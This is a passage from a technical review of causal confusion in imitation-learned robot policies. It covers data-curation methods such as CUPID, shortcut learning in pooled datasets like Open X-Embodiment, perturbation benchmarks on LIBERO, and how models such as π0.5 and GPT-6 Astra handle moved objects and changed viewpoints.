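For the bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, where the background colour was the spurious cue, Agia and colleagues used 120 demonstrations:

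| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. In tests with that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of 25 runs. CUPID gave low scores to the horizontal pulls with a white background. After the researchers used the scores to remove half of the demonstrations and retrained the policy, the success rate rose to 84%.

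Methods that select demonstrations by quality hardly helped. They prefer smooth, predictable movements, and the horizontal pull is the more predictable of the two.

CUPID can work even if every trial run fails. In another task, the robot had to move a box under a shelf, and two thirds of the demonstrations showed it sliding the box. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time. The scores identified the sliding demonstrations as the source of the failures. Policies trained on the selected data mostly picked the box up instead and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

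CUPID has several weaknesses. The user has to choose how many demonstrations to remove, and in one simulated task removing almost any of them made the policy worse. CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can't detect when two are useful only together. The scores are noisy when there are few trial runs, although the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs in two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 in a harder one. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

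### What could work in the corner maze

None of these studies used the skewed maze dataset. What follows is reasoning from how the methods work, not a set of results.

OREO would probably not help, because no code stands for the corner alone. The corner is made of the same floor and walls as the rest of the maze. The cheese, however, could have its own code, and OREO would then hide the cheese in half of the training pictures. When the cheese is hidden, the best guess is the corner, which is right about 97% of the time, so OREO would give the policy more practice at following the wrong rule.

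Varying the starting state could even remove the right cue. Suppose the designer randomises where the mouse starts but leaves the cheese in the corner. Because the cheese's position is constant, the method would find no statistical relation between it and the expert's actions, and would mask it. The guarantee by Pfrommer and colleagues rules this out only if the starting states include every possible position of the cheese. Recordings like that would no longer be skewed, so they would solve most of the problem without a mask.

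Recombining scenes looks more promising, since a program could move the cheese in the 6,000 fixed-goal recordings. But CAIAC in its present form would run into two problems:

- In the kitchen, the swapped objects had nothing to do with the current task, so the robot's action was still right. In the maze, the expert walks to the corner *because* the cheese is there. If the program moves the cheese and keeps the action, a cloned policy learns to ignore the cheese. The penalty in conservative Q-learning would have the same effect, because it favours recorded actions.
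- On the last step, the mouse's move determines whether it gets the cheese. CAIAC would count the cheese as affected by the action and leave it in place, so the new data would never show the mouse arriving at an empty corner.

A modified version could avoid both problems by moving the cheese on the last step too, recalculating the rewards, and training with a method that doesn't favour recorded actions. The mouse would then get no reward at the empty corner and a reward of 10 whenever it crossed a square to which the program had moved the cheese. The expert recordings lack these experiences. The designer would have to know the reward rule and find another way to stop the agent from overestimating actions that the recordings don't contain.

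In a fixed-goal maze, gaze would be ambiguous in the same way as the actions, because a player who looks at the cheese also looks at the corner. A network that was always active in the top right would match the gaze mask in nearly every episode. Gaze worked well in the Atari games because the printed action was in a different place from the things players needed to see.

A marker on the cheese would be more informative than gaze because it identifies the object and not just the place. In the junction example, the goal cue had a strength of only 0.2 because the cheese is hard to find in the pixels. If the policy received the cheese's position directly, the strength might be 1. The first gradient would then be 0.5 for the goal cue and 0.468 for the corner cue, and after one update the model would get even the rare cases right. However, CIVIL has to learn to find the cheese without its marker,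 and a network trained on the skewed recordings could learn to output "top right" every time. A detector trained on other pictures would avoid this problem.

CUPID could work if the cheese were placed at random in every trial maze. Most runs would then fail, and the fixed-goal episodes should get the lowest scores. If the cheese were placed in the same proportions as in the recordings, there would be a 44% chance that all 25 trial mazes had the fixed goal. In that case, the policy would probably succeed in all of them, and the demonstrations that taught it to go to the corner would get higher scores.

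The designer would then have to decide how many to remove:

| Fixed-goal episodes removed | Episodes left | Varied-goal share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,200 | 3.2% |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 1,200 | 16.7% |
| 5,800 | 400 | 50% |

Fully balancing the data would discard 94% of it, including thousands of examples of how to get around walls. Active sampling can reach the same balance without discarding anything, and it doesn't need trial runs. CUPID would have an advantage mainly if all the networks in the ensemble had learned the corner rule, because a failed trial run would still reveal the mistake.

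## Whether large robot models still rely on position and viewpoint

Developers of general-purpose robots hope that large, pooled datasets will produce policies that can handle new objects and rooms. They mostly train vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and output robot movements. A VLA usually starts as a network already trained to connect pictures with text, then learns to control a robot, mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations.

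Pooling recordings helps against a spurious cue only if some of them contradict the cue. If one laboratory always films from the left and records a robot picking up cans, while another always films from the right and records a robot folding towels, the camera's position perfectly predicts the task in the combined data. The corner in the offline maze recordings was a less reliable cue.

### How pooling ties tasks to scenes

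Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this pattern in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of separately collected robot datasets with over a million episodes. In a simulator, they tested three policies trained on this data. When told to put the spoon on the towel, a task from one dataset, all three instead picked up a Coke can, which was a task found only in another dataset.

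The researchers examined 27 of the pooled datasets. Of about 182,000 different tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset. To measure visual variety, they used pretrained networks to turn the first picture of each episode into a list of numbers, then calculated

diversity = 1 / average of e^(−t × d²)

Here d is the distance between two pictures from the same dataset, and t sets how similar two pictures must be to count as close. With t at 20, a dataset would score 1.2 if every pair had a d² of 0.01, and about 22,000 if every pair had a d² of 0.5. The robot datasets scored far lower than common image collections, and even DROID, which was designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections.

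The same formula, applied to pairs of pictures from different datasets, measures how separate the datasets are. By this measure, the robot datasets were more separate than the image collections when only close matches counted, but less separate when looser matches counted too. Most of the robot datasets show an indoor tabletop, so they look broadly alike, but hardly any two share nearly identical pictures.

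Xing and colleagues also calculate how much the viewpoint reveals about the task when two datasets share neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint each, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints each, C is 8 and the result is 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a picture came from, but that leaves four possible tasks.

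They also conclude that the link disappears if both datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. This can't be true in general, because the link also depends on how often each one occurs. Suppose one dataset uses camera A 90% of the time and shows task A 90% of the time, independently, while the other does the same with camera B and task B. Both datasets contain both cameras and both tasks, but in the pool, 82% of the pictures from camera A show task A. The maze recordings have the same weakness, since they include other cheese positions only rarely.

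### Experiments with two cameras

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They built pairs of small datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of object positions, then swapped the pairing in the test. They trained two small policies from scratch and fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained VLA. All three relied on the camera angle when the ranges of angles were narrow and far apart. They relied on it less when the ranges were wider or closer together.

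More variety could also make performance worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success in the swapped test fell to zero.

They then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two tasks, each filmed by a different camera. People scored each test run from video, giving 1 if the arm clearly did the task that usually went with the camera, 0.5 if the behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

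| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third task filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated pictures from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task helped even though the two original tasks were still tied to their cameras, probably because each camera now went with two tasks and the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. The effect is large, but each condition had only ten trials, and no control condition added the same number of demonstrations of the original kind instead.

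Xing and colleagues recommend varying the important factors independently within each dataset, making datasets overlap in those factors, and keeping fixed whatever is hard to vary. Under this advice, a laboratory with two tasks, two cameras and time for 40 demonstrations would record 10 demonstrations of each task with each camera, rather than 20 of each task with a different camera for each. They warn that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can worsen generalisation. They did not identify which cues policies trained on the full pool rely on, and they did not test generated pictures at that scale.

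### What the perturbation benchmarks measure

The standard LIBERO test uses the same tasks as the training data, with barely visible changes in where objects start. A policy that has memorised where each object belongs can therefore score above 90%. Two benchmarks from 2025 make larger changes.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks. The table gives success rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, another widely tested VLA.

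| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | General robustness |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | General robustness |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | General robustness |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | General robustness |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | General robustness |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | Partly reliance on position |
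| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% | Understanding of language |

The largest drops in performance are poor evidence of causal confusion. Changing a feature tests for reliance on a spurious cue only if that feature predicted the right action during training. In the experiments with two cameras, the viewpoint did predict the task. If every task uses the same camera viewpoint, it can't predict the task. Moving the camera still shifts everything in the picture, though, so a policy can fail because it misjudges distances.

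Moving the target object directly tests whether a model relies on position. Fei and colleagues found that several models handled added objects well but did much worse when the target moved. The table doesn't show this difference because it combines the two results. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests larger moves. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5, the successor to π0, failed beyond about 0.4. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its empty gripper.

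A good score with reworded instructions doesn't show that a policy follows them, because a policy that ignores instructions would also score well. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the instructions. π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of LIBERO episodes, compared with 96.9% with instructions. In the one group of tasks that all take place in the same scene, it succeeded in only 10.2%, because the picture doesn't reveal which task to do.

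Fang and colleagues also gave the robot new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the scene's old training task 60.9% of the time. Because it could still complete the old task so often, a general loss of skill can't be the main explanation for its failures.

### Finding the object but reaching for its old place

A policy that reaches for an object's usual place may lack information about where the object is now, or it may have that information and not use it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. When the target swapped places with another object, five of the models almost always went to the target's old place. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the target in its new place in 42 of 200 episodes.

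When the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for a different object, the models relied on two kinds of cue. Three models went where the scene's original task would have taken them, regardless of the instruction. The π models used the instruction as a cue for location, mostly going to where the newly requested object had been in training.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network's input draws information from another. The attention from an object's name followed the object to its new position in π0.5 but not in π0.

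The instruction can influence π0.5's movements directly or through the picture, by helping the network locate the named object. The researchers blocked each pathway separately. By a stricter count that excluded other objects' usual places, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the pathway through the picture reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct pathway increased it to 64. With every object in its usual place, the model without the direct pathway still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the harm from this pathway.

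This resembles the maze network that Mini and colleagues examined, in which the cheese and the corner had separate influences. The remedy is similar too. Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 refines random numbers into a movement. At each step, the researchers changed the adjustment v to

v + a × g − d

where g is the contribution of the pathway through the picture, d is that of the direct pathway, and a controls how much to strengthen g. They measured each contribution by blocking the pathway and seeing how v changed. On LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with moved targets, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without any retraining.

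### Newer models and remedies

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably. Fei and colleagues raised one model's total from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it on a more varied set of over 20,000 demonstrations. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% for a model that also learns to predict what will happen in the scene, only 2.1 points above π0.5. Large rearrangements of objects were still difficult for the *ΔWAM* model.

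Results on LIBERO-PRO separate the position cue from general robustness more clearly. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares π0.5 with a reasoning model, both trained on LIBERO:

| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects swap positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
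| Different task | 0.75% | 57.4% |

π0.5 is the more reliable model as long as the usual place is still right. The reasoning model is less skilled overall, but its success depends much less on the kind of change. Other measurements of π0.5 with swapped positions are similar, at 25.7% in *PREM* (2026) and 26.6% in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). The figure for different tasks is less certain, because the latter paper reports 26.0%.

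Some remedies help with one kind of change but hurt with another. A steering method in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* raised π0.5's success with swapped objects from 26.6% to 37.4%, but lowered its success with reworded instructions from 96.4% to 79.9%. The average over all four kinds of change stayed at about 59%. *PREM*, which adds a memory to π0.5, raised success with changed positions to 43.1%. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026), a policy scored 0% on all five tasks with swapped objects both before and after further reinforcement learning.

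*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the picture as the source of the misleading cue. Its method, built on π0.5, predicts each adjustment with and without the instruction. It takes the part of the first prediction that is at right angles to the second, doubles it, and adds it to the first prediction. For example, if the arm would move 3 cm right and 1 cm forward with the instruction, but only right without it, the result is 3 cm right and 3 cm forward. The method also filters the network's internal features.

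On a real robot arm, CofactVLA raised average success from 71.0% to 90.8% in familiar conditions and from 23.5% to 75.8% in unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar conditions included changes such as a checked background, so those results partly measure general robustness. On LIBERO-Plus, CofactVLA scored 69.1%. The paper presents this as the best result, but its comparison omits the 69.6% that Fei and colleagues had measured for OpenVLA-OFT.

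The pathway experiments also suggest that strengthening the instruction's influence could make the fault worse when the instruction itself sends the arm to an object's old position.

### What GPT-6 Astra's score shows

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can control a robot by outputting target positions, which a separate program turns into movements. Guo and colleagues report that, without any fine-tuning, it had a 99.6% success rate on one LIBERO-Plus task, putting a mug into a microwave, with changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose. They selected this task and two others because π0.5 did badly on them.

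GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8% of these tests without help, and the operator's corrections in its prompt accounted for the rest of the score.

The score shows that the changed scenes contain enough information to do the task, so π0.5 didn't fail there because the test was impossible. It doesn't show that imitation-trained policies have overcome causal confusion, because GPT-6 Astra had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations that kept the mug in one place. The test also changed only the camera and the arm, not the link between an object and its usual position.

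*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether a robot follows instructions. It starts a scene from the same state several times, naming a different object as the target each time. Ten imitation-trained policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, while a GPT-6 agent succeeded in 88%. Choosing objects at random would have scored 16%, and always picking the same object would have scored 0, so the policies' low score suggests that they tend to pick the same object whatever the instruction.

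The policies had learned from block tasks with one fixed goal each, so they never had to use the instructions to tell objects apart. But two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so such data don't always cause the fault. When Li and colleagues let an agent choose the target and a trained policy carry out the movement, the robot followed instructions better, though still not fully.

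This division of labour is also practical, because general models are slow and imprecise. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), the model struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers. A 30-second run by a simulated robot took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulation paused during each call.

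### Whether broader pretraining removes the fault

The case that broader training reduces reliance on position and viewpoint rests on the most broadly trained models. π0.5 tolerates larger moves than π0 and can still locate an object that has moved. The GPT-6 agent mostly chose the right target in cases where imitation-trained policies did worse than chance.

But π0.5 also shows that a policy can keep this ability and still go to the wrong place. After fine-tuning on demonstrations in which each object had its usual position, it could still find the object, but a habit of going to the usual position overrode that ability. The evidence suggests that broad pretraining makes this fault rarer but does not remove it in models that finish their training on narrow demonstrations. The fault also matters in ordinary use, since objects often swap places. These position tests did not include the newest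 policies, such as π0.7, which *WLA³* (2026) lists among recent generalist models.

It is still unclear whether GPT-6 Astra relies on position and viewpoint. Its successes show that it doesn't share the particular habits that LIBERO's demonstrations teach, but it may have others that a benchmark built around those demonstrations would miss. The reasoning model trained on LIBERO suggests that a model can learn from these tasks without becoming so dependent on position. However, it differs from π0.5 in both design and training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one broadly trained model separately on demonstrations with fixed and with varied object positions, and then move the objects.
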